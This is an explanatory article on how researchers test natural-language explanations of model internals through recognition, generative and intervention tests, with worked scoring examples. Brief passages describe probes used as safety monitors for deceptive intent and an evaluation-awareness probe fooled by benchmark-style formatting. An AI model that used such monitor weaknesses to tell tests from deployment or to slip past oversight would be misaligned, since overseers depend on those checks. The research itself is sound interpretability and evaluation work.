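# Generative and recognition tests of whether an explanation of a model is correct

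## Two questions to ask of an explanation

An explanation of an AI model states, usually in words, which inputs produce a given behaviour in the model or one of its parts. Researchers collect explanations of single units inside a language model, of detectors they attach to its internal state, of its answers, and of the scores that some models assign to other models' output. An explanation can be fluent but wrong, so researchers commonly use two kinds of test to check it. A recognition test scores an explanation by how well it predicts the model's behaviour on cases that were not created from the explanation. A generative test uses the explanation to write or edit inputs, then checks whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts. An explanation can pass either test and fail the other.

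*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit inside a language model that activates on the expression "under someone's belt", as in having ten marathons under one's belt. An automated procedure labelled the unit "belt". This label fits the recorded text that activates the unit. The passages that activate it most strongly do mention a belt, and unrelated passages seldom activate it strongly. But when a language model is given only the label and writes new passages to fit it, most of them don't activate the unit, because the label doesn't indicate that "belt" refers to the idiom rather than to belts on trousers or in cars.

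### What the explanations describe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers from them, layer by layer. An activation is the number one component produces for a given input. The unit in the example has a high activation on "three novels under her belt" and a low one on most sentences about clothing.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a hidden unit in one of a network's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weights model, that adds the token "John" to the output on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

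Many neurons activate on seemingly unrelated inputs, so much of the field turned to units that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns. It has one hidden layer, and researchers train it to reproduce the first model's activations with only a few hidden units above zero at a time. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) kept that number below 60 in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Each hidden unit is a sparse autoencoder feature, and one of theirs activates on phrases such as "forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back".

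Late in 2026 some researchers returned to studying neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons directly. The choice between neurons and autoencoder units hardly affects how to test a description, because a tester can measure the activation of either on any text. The word "feature" can therefore cover both.

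A label is a short description of what makes a feature activate. The label for the "retreat" feature begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". To produce it, Paulo and colleagues ran the model over a sample of 10 million tokens, recorded where each feature was active, and asked another language model to describe the pattern in 40 of the snippets where this feature was active. They put the cost of labeling a million features at $200. A million labels are too many to check by hand, so the tests also have to run automatically.

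A concept probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state and indicates whether some concept is present. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a probe for the concept of being tested. The probe is a direction, computed by taking the average activations on testing prompts and subtracting the average on deployment prompts (ones that look like ordinary use). A new prompt's position along that direction is the probe's reading. Probes began as diagnostic tools, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their more recent use as safety monitors, for instance to detect deceptive intent. The explanation to be tested here is just the name that the builders gave the probe.

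A self-explanation is a model's own stated reason for its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients' profiles differ only in age and the model reaches a different answer for each, so a faithful self-explanation should mention age.

A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train other models. In an example from *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the prompt asked for a cheetah, an elephant and a rabbit to be sorted into predators and prey. The reward model gave 5.125 to an answer that listed the animals one by one and 1.445 to an answer in a single sentence. The model does not output reasons for its scores. A rationale is a stated reason why a reward model scores one answer higher than another, and one rationale for this pair was "Uses bullet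 points or labels for clarity."

### An explanation as a claim about sets

These explanations look different, but each amounts to a claim about sets of inputs. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made this precise for neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. One example is the label "years between 2000 and 2003". The phrase refers to four years, but a language model handles only strings of text, so they let the label stand for the infinitely many strings that refer to those years, such as "2000", "2001" and "the year before 2002". Read this way, the label is the claim that the neuron activates on all of those strings and no others.

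Two sets are enough to state the claim for any feature:

- the active set A, which holds the inputs on which the feature activates;
- the label set C, which holds the inputs that fit the label.

The label is exactly right when A = C. It can go wrong in two directions. If "2001" is in C but does not activate the neuron, the label has predicted an activation that does not occur, which Huang and colleagues count as a Type I error. If "pizza" activates the neuron, there is an input in A that lies outside C, and that is a Type II error. The usual measures follow directly, with the bars standing for the number of inputs in a set:

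precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|

recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|

Type I errors lower precision, and Type II errors lower recall. Since both sets are in practice endless, a tester estimates precision and recall from finite samples, and the estimates depend heavily on the choice of sample.

A tester can also measure what belongs to A, once they have fixed a threshold (Huang and colleagues used zero), but has to judge what belongs to C by interpreting language. For example, Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. They decided that it does, and remark that explanations often need explaining themselves.

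EleutherAI, a research group that published an early open-source pipeline for labelling features, gives an example of a feature that can be labelled too broadly or too narrowly. The feature activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it covers every text that activates the feature but also many that don't, so it has high recall and low precision. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't", so it has high precision and low recall.

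### From A to C, and from C to A

A recognition test starts from text whose activations the tester already knows. The tester samples active and inactive passages from a corpus and gives them, with the label, to a judge, usually another language model. The judge uses only the label to sort the passages into active and inactive. The score depends mainly on how much of A the label covers and how well it excludes the inactive passages in the sample.

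A generative test runs the other way. A writer, again usually a language model, receives the label and no examples, and produces texts to match. The tester then feeds those texts to the model under study and counts how many activate the feature. In symbols, with x for a piece of text, the two tests estimate different probabilities:

recognition: P(x ∈ C | x ∈ A) and P(x ∉ C | x ∉ A), for x from a corpus

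generation: P(x ∈ A), for x that a writer produces from the label

The generative figure resembles precision but differs from it because no writer samples C evenly. A writer given the label "belt" produces typical members of C, which are about clothing and machinery, and hardly ever produces the idiom. A writer's habits can also inflate a label's score. EleutherAI notes that a writer given the broad label "stop" might only produce sentences with "don't", so the test would not show what the feature does after "won't". Generation therefore measures how often the members of C that a writer produces lie in A.

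In the belt example, A is a small part of C. The label covers all the active passages and excludes most random inactive ones, which rarely mention belts of any sort. But the writer's passages fall in the large remainder of C, where the feature does not activate. With "stop after don't", C is instead a part of A. Written examples will activate the feature nearly every time, but a judge who relies on the label will reject the real cases that follow "won't", perhaps half of the total. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, draw the same contrast between broad and precise labels, and call the two properties recognition and specification.

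Huang and colleagues combine parts of both tests in a single "observational mode". To look for Type I errors, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a label and place each in a sentence, which is a generative test. To look for Type II errors, they searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fits the label, which is the coverage part of a recognition test. They applied this to 300 labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, all of which had scored well in an earlier evaluation. Mean precision was 0.64 and mean recall was 0.50. On average, then, roughly a third of the text that matched a label failed to activate the neuron, and half of the text that activated the neuron did not match the label.

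### Where the inputs come from

Both tests use new data. Although a recognition test uses recorded passages, a careful one scores a label on held-out passages, which played no role in producing it. Puri and colleagues wrote labels from one part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and scored them on another. Pepper and colleagues also score recognition on held-out contexts.

A recognition test takes its inputs from a corpus, while a generative test uses inputs written from the explanation. Held-out text resembles the text from which the label came, so it has the same gaps. If a corpus rarely mentions leather belts, a second sample from it will rarely mention them either, and the label "belt" will look just as good on that sample. A generative test can fill this gap because text written from the label can be entirely about leather belts.

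A generative test can still use a corpus for comparison. Puri and colleagues measure whether passages written by a language model activate a feature more strongly than passages drawn at random from their dataset. They could instead have compared against passages that the language model was asked to write without the concept, but they expected those to be unnatural, much as when you tell someone not to think about pink elephants.

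### Changing the model instead of the text

Unlike recognition and generative tests, an intervention test changes the model's internal state directly and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Huang and colleagues used prompts of the form "The year after Y is", which the model completes with the next year. They recorded a neuron's value on a prompt with one year, then substituted that value while running the model on a prompt with a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the model should give the answer to the first prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested play such a role. Puri and colleagues scaled a feature's activation by factors from −50 to 50 and had a language model rate whether the continuations contained more of the concept.

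A label is a claim about which inputs activate a feature, so a failed intervention does not refute it. A model may encode a concept in some unit without using that unit to produce its answer. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9b, a Google model, that causes the model to output words associated with reputation, though no simple description fits the inputs that activate it. Similarly, an existing automated description of when the "John" neuron activates does not mention John.

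Some papers use "intervention" more loosely. For example, He and colleagues use it for edits to an answer that a reward model then scores again. These edits change the text but not the reward model, so they belong with generative tests.

### The tests for each kind of explanation

| Explanation | Recognition test | Generative test |
|---|---|---|
| Feature label | A judge uses the label to sort recorded active and inactive text | A writer produces text from the label, and the tester measures the activation |
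| Name of a concept probe | The probe sorts existing prompts with and without the concept | The tester writes prompts that separate the concept from its usual form, and takes the probe's reading |
| Self-explanation | An observer uses it to predict the model's answers to related cases from a dataset | The tester changes the factor that the explanation names, and asks the model again |
| Rationale for a reward model | A judge uses it to guess which answer scored higher | An editor adds the stated trait to one answer or removes it from the other, and the reward model scores the result |

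A generative test can show that a probe's name is wrong, even if the name seemed well supported. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote prompts typical of ordinary deployment in the format of a benchmark, such as multiple choice. A standard probe for "this is an evaluation" classified 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as evaluations because it had learned the format.

The two kinds of test are easy to confuse when applied to self-explanations, because both may involve altered inputs. Mayne and colleagues use a recognition test. They take records from existing datasets that differ from the original in at most two features, and ask whether an observer predicts the model's output better with the explanation than without it. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the observer predicts the model's output on counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the original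 input. This is also a recognition test unless somebody uses the explanation to decide what to alter. A tester who reads "I based this on the patient's age", changes only the age, and asks the model again has run a generative test.

He and colleagues run both tests on rationales. In the recognition test, a judge sees a rationale and two answers in random order and picks the answer that matches the rationale better. The rationale succeeds if the judge picks the answer with the higher reward. In one example of the generative test, the prompt was "Why can cattle fly?" and the rationale was that the reward model scores responses higher when they answer directly before giving context. An editor put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front of a rambling answer, and its reward rose from 0.297 to 3.031. The rambling answer had falsely stated that cattle have wings or can fly, so the new opening made it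 more accurate as well as more direct, and the rise could reflect either change. The edit in the other direction is better evidence, because the editor moved a good answer's conclusion after the reasons without making the answer any less true, and the reward fell from 7.062 to 5.750.

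## How to run a recognition test on a feature label

A recognition test on a feature label has six steps:

1. The tester runs the model over a large collection of text and records the feature's activation on every token.
2. A language model reads some of the active passages and writes the label.
3. The tester holds out other active passages.
4. The tester chooses passages on which the feature was inactive.
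5. The judge reads the label and predicts how the feature behaves on a mixture of held-out active passages and inactive ones.
6. The tester compares the predictions with the record and computes a score.

The collected text limits which features anyone can test. Paulo and colleagues recorded the activations of an autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer on their 10 million tokens. About 15% of the features never activated, and another 15% activated at most 200 times. On the Pile, only 1% never activated. They also showed the label writer 32 tokens at a time, and note that such short passages make features with complex patterns harder to identify.

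Three protocols are common for the last two steps. In simulation the judge predicts a number for every token, in detection it answers yes or no for each passage, and in fuzzing it says whether the marked tokens are the right ones.

### Simulation

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation for the neurons of GPT-2, using GPT-4 both to write the labels and to judge them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to autoencoder features. They took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and rescaled the feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 received five of the twenty fragments with the highest activations, along with the number for each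 token, and wrote a label. GPT-3.5 then received the label and ten new fragments, five with high activations and five random ones, and predicted the number for every token.

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the recorded and predicted numbers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula that OpenAI's code uses, which pools the tokens of all the fragments:

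r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here a is the recorded activation on a token, p is the prediction for that token, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all tokens. Suppose a feature's activations on the four tokens "novels under her belt" are 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the judge predicts 0, 0, 5 and 5. Both averages are 2.5, the numerator is 25 and the denominator is √(75 × 25), or about 43.3, so r is about 0.58. Predictions of 0, 0, 0 and 5 would score a perfect 1, even though the last is half the true activation, because multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation. A simulation score therefore measures how well a label predicts the pattern of activation across tokens, but not its overall scale. A score near 0 means that the predictions have little or no linear relation to the activations.

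In its summary of the GPT-2 work, OpenAI reports that GPT-4 wrote labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also warns that a high-scoring label describes only a correlation and could do very badly on text unlike that in the test.

### Detection

In Paulo and colleagues' version of detection, the judge sees the label and five passages in random order, with nothing marked in them. It answers with a list of five digits, 1 for each passage that should activate the feature and 0 for each that should not. Each passage's chance of being active does not depend on the other four, so the judge cannot answer by elimination.

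The prompt also contains solved examples, but even these leave room for interpretation. In one, the label is about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The answer key marks a passage about a tackle and a guard as a match, but not one about a defensive end.

Every answer falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is an active passage that the judge calls active, and a false negative (FN) is an active passage that it misses. A false positive (FP) is an inactive passage that the judge calls active, and a true negative (TN) is one that it correctly rejects. Four scores follow:

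precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

Precision and recall mean the same as they did for the sets A and C, except that the judge now decides whether a passage fits the label. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either is low. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on active passages and on inactive ones, so it does not depend on how many of each the test contains. EleutherAI used it because its first version of detection had 50 active passages and only 20 inactive ones. A judge that called every passage active would have been right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5.

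### A worked example

Suppose a tester has twenty snippets for the feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Ten are active, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop". Of the ten inactive snippets, eight are about unrelated subjects and two contain "stop" in another context, such as "the bus stop". Suppose also that the judge applies each label exactly as written.

With the label "the word stop", the judge accepts all ten active snippets and wrongly accepts the two inactive snippets that contain the word. Precision is 10/12, or 0.83, and recall is 1. F1 is 0.91 and balanced accuracy is 0.90. With the label "stop after don't", the judge accepts six of the ten active snippets and no inactive ones. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.6. F1 is 0.75 and balanced accuracy is 0.80, both lower than for the broader label.

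The result depends on the inactive snippets. Suppose that the tester replaces all ten with snippets that contain "stop" in other settings:

| Label | Inactive snippets | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 8 unrelated, 2 with "stop" | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| "stop after don't" | 8 unrelated, 2 with "stop" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| "the word stop" | 10 with "stop" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
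| "stop after don't" | 10 with "stop" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The narrow label now scores better. The broad label scores the same as a judge that always answers "active", so its F1 of 0.67 is less impressive than it looks.

Precision from a test like this is also a poor guide to precision in ordinary text, where far fewer than half of passages are active. If a label covers every active passage and wrongly admits 1% of inactive ones, its precision is 0.99 in a test with equal numbers of each. In a corpus where one passage in 1,000 is active, 100,000 passages would include 100 active ones and 999 false positives, so the same label's precision would be about 0.09.

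### Fuzzing

A judge can get a detection item right by recognising the topic of the passage, without knowing which words activate the feature. Fuzzing tests whether the label identifies those words. Every passage used in fuzzing activates the feature, and the tester marks some tokens in each. In correct items, the tester marks tokens where the feature was active, and in the others, randomly chosen tokens where it was not. The judge reads the label and five marked passages. It should answer 1 for a passage if every marked token fits the label, and 0 otherwise.

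EleutherAI took seven active passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range and marked five correctly and two incorrectly, for a total of 70 items. The number of wrong marks matched the average number of marks in the whole set. For the "stop" feature, a correct item might mark "stop" in "I won't stop now" and an incorrect one might mark "now". The label "the word stop" would score very well on such items despite omitting "don't" and "won't", because the active passages rarely contain a second, inactive "stop". Fuzzing therefore gives a high score to a label that names the right words, usually even if it omits the context they need.

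The judges in EleutherAI's first experiments did badly on the incorrect items. Fuzzing and detection results mostly agreed on active passages, but the judges failed to pick out the wrong marks in fuzzing. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for them. Chen found that the way a pipeline crops passages and places marks can also reveal the answers.

Two examples from Paulo and colleagues show that the protocols can give the same label very different scores. One label, for a feature that activates on phrases such as "is needed", began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing. The judge could recognise the right kind of verb when it was marked, but so many English sentences contain one that the label hardly separates active passages from inactive ones. The other label described web addresses with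 query parameters. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the judge had to work out which part of each address activates the feature.

### Cost and agreement

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring each label on 100 passages. Simulation has two rows because the judge can either produce its predictions one token at a time or process a whole passage at once. The second method is faster, but it needs the probabilities that the judge assigns to tokens in its own prompt, which providers of the leading closed models did not supply.

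| Protocol | Input tokens per label | Output tokens per label | 100,000 labels, Llama 70b | 100,000 labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, whole passage | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

These are 2024 prices, but the token counts alone make simulation at least five times as expensive as the other two.

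Detection and fuzzing take less compute than simulation and partly reproduce its results. EleutherAI averaged each label's balanced accuracy on the two protocols and found that the average had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. It treated this as a sanity check because it did not regard simulation as the truth about a label. Paulo and colleagues later computed the correlation for each protocol separately, using 800 labels of Gemma 2 9b features. Fuzzing correlated with simulation at 0.74 and detection at only 0.46. This makes sense, because fuzzing and simulation both depend on which tokens are active, while detection depends on which passages are. Fuzzing is therefore the better substitute for simulation, while detection is more informative about whether a label picks out the right contexts.

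People also rated, on a four-point scale, how well 81 labels described the passages that activate their features. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Fuzzing had an advantage in this comparison because the raters considered whether a label described the active tokens, which is close to what fuzzing tests.

### Strong activations or all of them

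The simulation protocol draws half of its fragments from the strongest activations because its sample holds only 640 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this much random text would rarely include a strong activation of any but the most common features. They consider random fragments the better test when the sample is large enough, and their scores on random fragments alone were much lower.

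A random sample can be useless for testing the label of a rare feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about one token in 10,000. A random sample may well contain neither. A judge that always answers "inactive" would then have perfect accuracy with any label, including one that mentions only Socrates.

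Strong activations alone are not a good sample either, because testing on them favours narrow labels. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples concern buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A label written from those examples scored 0.74 on detection over the whole activation range. A label written from examples of every strength also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.93. A test that used only the strongest examples would not have shown this difference.

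Sampling from the whole range can also mislead the writer of the label. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a clear label about food and leftovers, with a detection score of 0.89. Examples of every strength led to a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. The choice mattered less across more than 500 features, where the median detection score was 0.72 for labels written from the strongest examples and 0.74 for those written from the whole range.

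Weak activations may also matter to the model. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the neurons of an image classifier one at a time and measured the effect on its output. The 0.2% of images with the highest activations accounted for about 1.5% of a neuron's total effect. One neuron activated strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals, so a label about winter sports would pass a test on its strongest activations but miss the dog-like animals. Neurons in an image classifier activate on far more inputs than autoencoder features do, so the exact share may not carry over to language models.

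The usual compromise is to take equal numbers of active passages from each tenth of the activation range. Paulo and colleagues took ten from each. Even then, detection doesn't distinguish weak activations from strong ones. Zhang and Wang instead show the judge one passage with low activation, one with medium and one with high, and ask it to rank them using only the label. For 80 artificial features, they compared a correct label with one that swapped the medium and high cases. The ranking test scored the correct label higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22. Ranking is the better choice when a label describes degree, such as "activates more on angrier text".

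### Random inactive text or near misses

Most autoencoder features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random inactive passage almost never resembles an active one. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that these passages cannot show whether a feature activates on a word everywhere or only in one context. A label that names the right topic can therefore score well on random inactive text, however broad it is. It must also state the conditions under which the feature activates to score well on near misses, which are inactive passages that resemble active ones.

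EleutherAI looked for near misses in passages that activate neighbouring features, meaning those whose directions in the model's internal state are close to that of the feature under test. These passages often have a similar subject, but they may also activate the original feature. EleutherAI put these results in an appendix because its method did not fully account for this overlap. A tester can avoid the problem by measuring the original feature on each candidate passage and keeping only those where it is inactive. A simpler method is to search the corpus for a word such as "stop", which will find plenty of passages that contain the word but don't activate the feature.

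### The judge and the size of the sample

A score also depends on the judge. Using the same labels, Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as the judge and 0.70 with the 8-billion-parameter version. Scores from different judges are therefore not directly comparable. Human judges avoid some of the failings of models, but few projects can pay them to read hundreds of passages for every label.

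Many studies use the same model to write the labels and to judge them. Oikarinen and Weng advise against this, because the labeler and the judge might share a misunderstanding. If the model misuses a word in a label and misreads it the same way when judging, the label scores well even though it would mislead a person. Using a judge from a different developer reduces the risk.

The random choice of passages has a large effect on scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring of about 250 features per model, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. A share of 1 means each feature keeps its score, and 0 means a feature's repeated scores are no more alike than the scores of different features. They regard anything under 0.5 as poor.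 When they changed only the random draw of active passages, the share for detection was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other, and the share for simulation was about zero. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another little more than they would by chance.

Fuzzing was slightly more stable across draws, at 0.35 and 0.16, but it was by far the most sensitive to wording. When they paraphrased the labels, the share was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection and 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. A fuzzing score may therefore reflect a label's wording as much as its meaning.

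Averages over many features were much steadier, with mean detection scores for one model staying between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora. An average can therefore support a claim about a whole set of labels even when the scores of individual labels are mostly noise. For a single label, the tester should repeat the test on several draws and report the spread. Larger samples narrow that spread. If a label's true recall is 0.8, the measured recall will typically fall between 0.67 and 0.93 in a test on ten active passages, and between 0.76 and 0.84 in a test on 100.

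### Intruder detection

A low score can mean that the label is bad, or that the feature's examples have nothing in common for a label to describe. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test the second possibility without using a label. They show the judge five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature with similar strength, and the fifth activates other features but not this one. They mark the active tokens in the four, and an equal number of random tokens in the fifth. The judge has to pick the passage that doesn't activate the feature, and would be right 20% of the time by guessing.

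Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features of a small language model and found the intruder 65% of the time. Their accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually found the intruder less often than the human judges did, but its scores ranked the features in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

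Intruder detection tests whether a feature's examples share something a reader can notice. A high score does not support any particular label. An intruder would be easy to spot among examples that activate the "under someone's belt" feature, but the label "belt" would still wrongly include belts worn with trousers. The test is most useful alongside detection. If judges find the intruder easily but a label scores badly on detection, the examples have a pattern that the label misses, and it is worth looking for a better one. If both scores are low, a new label is less likely to help. However, the intruder is usually on a different subject from the other four passages, so a high score may show only that the examples share a topic.

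In a variant of the task, all five passages activate the feature, and the intruder differs only in how strongly it does so. If a feature stood for one concept that is either present or absent, the judge would have to guess and would be right about 20% of the time. But when four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70b identified the intruder 51% of the time. For many features, the weakest activations therefore come from recognisably different text, and a label that fits the strongest examples may not fit the weakest.

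## How to tell whether a recognition score depends on the label

A high recognition score supports a label only if a wrong label, or no label, would have scored lower on the same items. Sometimes a wrong label or no label would score about as high, because the way a pipeline builds its test items can reveal the answers, or because some measures barely change when a label gets much worse.

### Answers hidden in the test items

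Chen looked for giveaways in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features, their labels and test results. The sample covered 500 random autoencoder features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 stored runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70b judged nearly all of the runs. A typical run has 20 active passages and five inactive ones.

Neuronpedia cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak usually falls on the ninth token, as it did in 91.3% of the active passages. The pipeline then marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the passage's maximum, which nearly always includes the ninth. In inactive passages it chooses the positions at random but resets the random number generator to the same seed each time, so the marks are in the same places in every inactive passage, and almost never on the ninth token.

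A rule can score well on a recognition test without using the label. Chen's rule answers "yes" whenever the centre token has a mark, and ignores the label and the words of the passage. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, while the language-model judges, which were given both the label and the words, averaged 0.838.

The number of marks distinguishes active from inactive passages just as well. In an inactive passage, the pipeline places as many marks as there are active tokens in the average active passage, rounded up. That count includes weakly active tokens, which are not marked in active passages. Inactive passages therefore average 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for active ones. A rule that only counts marks reached 0.969.

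Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. The stored activations determine the marks on active passages and the number of marks on inactive ones. Only the positions of the marks on inactive passages depend on the inferred seed. If those positions were spread evenly at random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the judges on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is no clear lead. The counting rule is safer evidence because it works whatever the seed was.

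Other pipelines have different cues. Chen also examined newer Neuronpedia runs for Gemma 2 2B, and built items with delphi, the current version of EleutherAI's pipeline:

| Fuzzing items | Explanation-free rule | Rule | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | The centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | The number of marks differs from the number on inactive items | 0.969 | 0.838 |
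| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | The centre token has a mark | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | The number of marks differs from the number on inactive items | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default settings | One particular position has no mark | 0.978 | not run |

The Gemma passages are 127 tokens long and the feature's activation can peak anywhere in them, so the centre rule is nearly useless there. These runs cover only 12 features. In delphi, every inactive passage has a mark at the same position, while only 4.3% of active passages have one there. Chen also found a more ordinary leak in delphi. Ten of each feature's 50 test passages had also been given to the model that wrote the label, so they were not held out.

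Simulators can also score well using cues other than the label. On Neuronpedia's GPT-2 passages, predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for all the others gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the recorded activations. In OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL neurons, each file lists the five fragments with the strongest activations first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else scores 0.227, while GPT-4's published simulations of the same 400 neurons score 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the fragments in that order, so it could not have used this cue. The comparison shows how much of a simulation score comes from knowing which fragments are active at all.

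A tester can separate that part from the rest. Chen splits the simulation score r into two terms:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η′²) + r_b × η × η′

Here r_w is the correlation between recorded and predicted activations after subtracting each fragment's average, and r_b is the correlation between the fragments' averages. η is the score a simulator would get by predicting each fragment's true average for every token in it, and η′ is the equivalent for the predictions. The first term rises when the simulator finds the right tokens within a fragment, and the second rises when it finds the right fragments. On the 400 neurons, η averaged 0.288, so a simulator given only each fragment's average activation would have outscored GPT-4.

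### Whether the judges use the cues

A cue in the data affects the recognition score only if the judges use it. The judges' scores suggest that they did not fully use the centre cue, since doing so would have brought their scores close to 0.98.

Chen tested this more directly on items where the cue and the right answer disagree. The first 50 features had only 16 such items for each of three judges: 11 active passages without a mark in the centre, and five inactive passages with one. A judge that followed the cue would get all 16 wrong. The judges accepted nine, nine and ten of the 11 active passages, and all three rejected all five inactive ones. This is good evidence against heavy reliance on the centre cue, but 16 items are too few to detect a small effect. It is still unclear whether the judges used the mark count. They did somewhat better on features where the counting rule also did better,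 with rank correlations of about 0.3, but that could be because features with sharp activations are easier for both.

The danger is greater for judges trained on such items. Chen trained a small language model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on new features with their labels, and an identical model given no labels scored 0.438, 83% as high. The first model's score fell to 0.193 on passages without the position cue.

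For those passages, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text for 49 of the GPT-2 features. Each feature had five windows around an activation, with the peak at a random position, and five random windows. The centre rule scored 0.003 on this text, and the best single position, chosen with knowledge of the answers, scored only 0.015. The main simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of generating text. It scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled among the features. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from finding the right tokens within a window. Llama 3.1 8b scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so both simulators were using the labels.

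Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages were higher, averaging 0.478, although those passages are shorter and include a larger share of active ones. The features ranked in a similar order in both sets of scores, with a rank correlation of 0.732. Chen therefore found no proof that the cues had distorted published rankings of features. But a reader who sees a score of 0.838 on the stored fuzzing items cannot tell how much of it is due to the label.

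### Making the label worse on purpose

A sound measure should fall when the label gets worse, even if the items contain no cues. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) check whether common measures do. They describe a test as a comparison of two lists, one with the feature's activation on each input in a dataset and the other with a 1 for each input that fits the label and a 0 for each that doesn't. They show that 19 published evaluation methods fit this description. The methods differ in the formula that compares the lists, who or what supplies the 1s and 0s, the dataset, and whether they score whole inputs or smaller parts such as tokens.

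One example is an image-model neuron that activates on pets. The dataset has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs in both sets A and C divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
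| "animal" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

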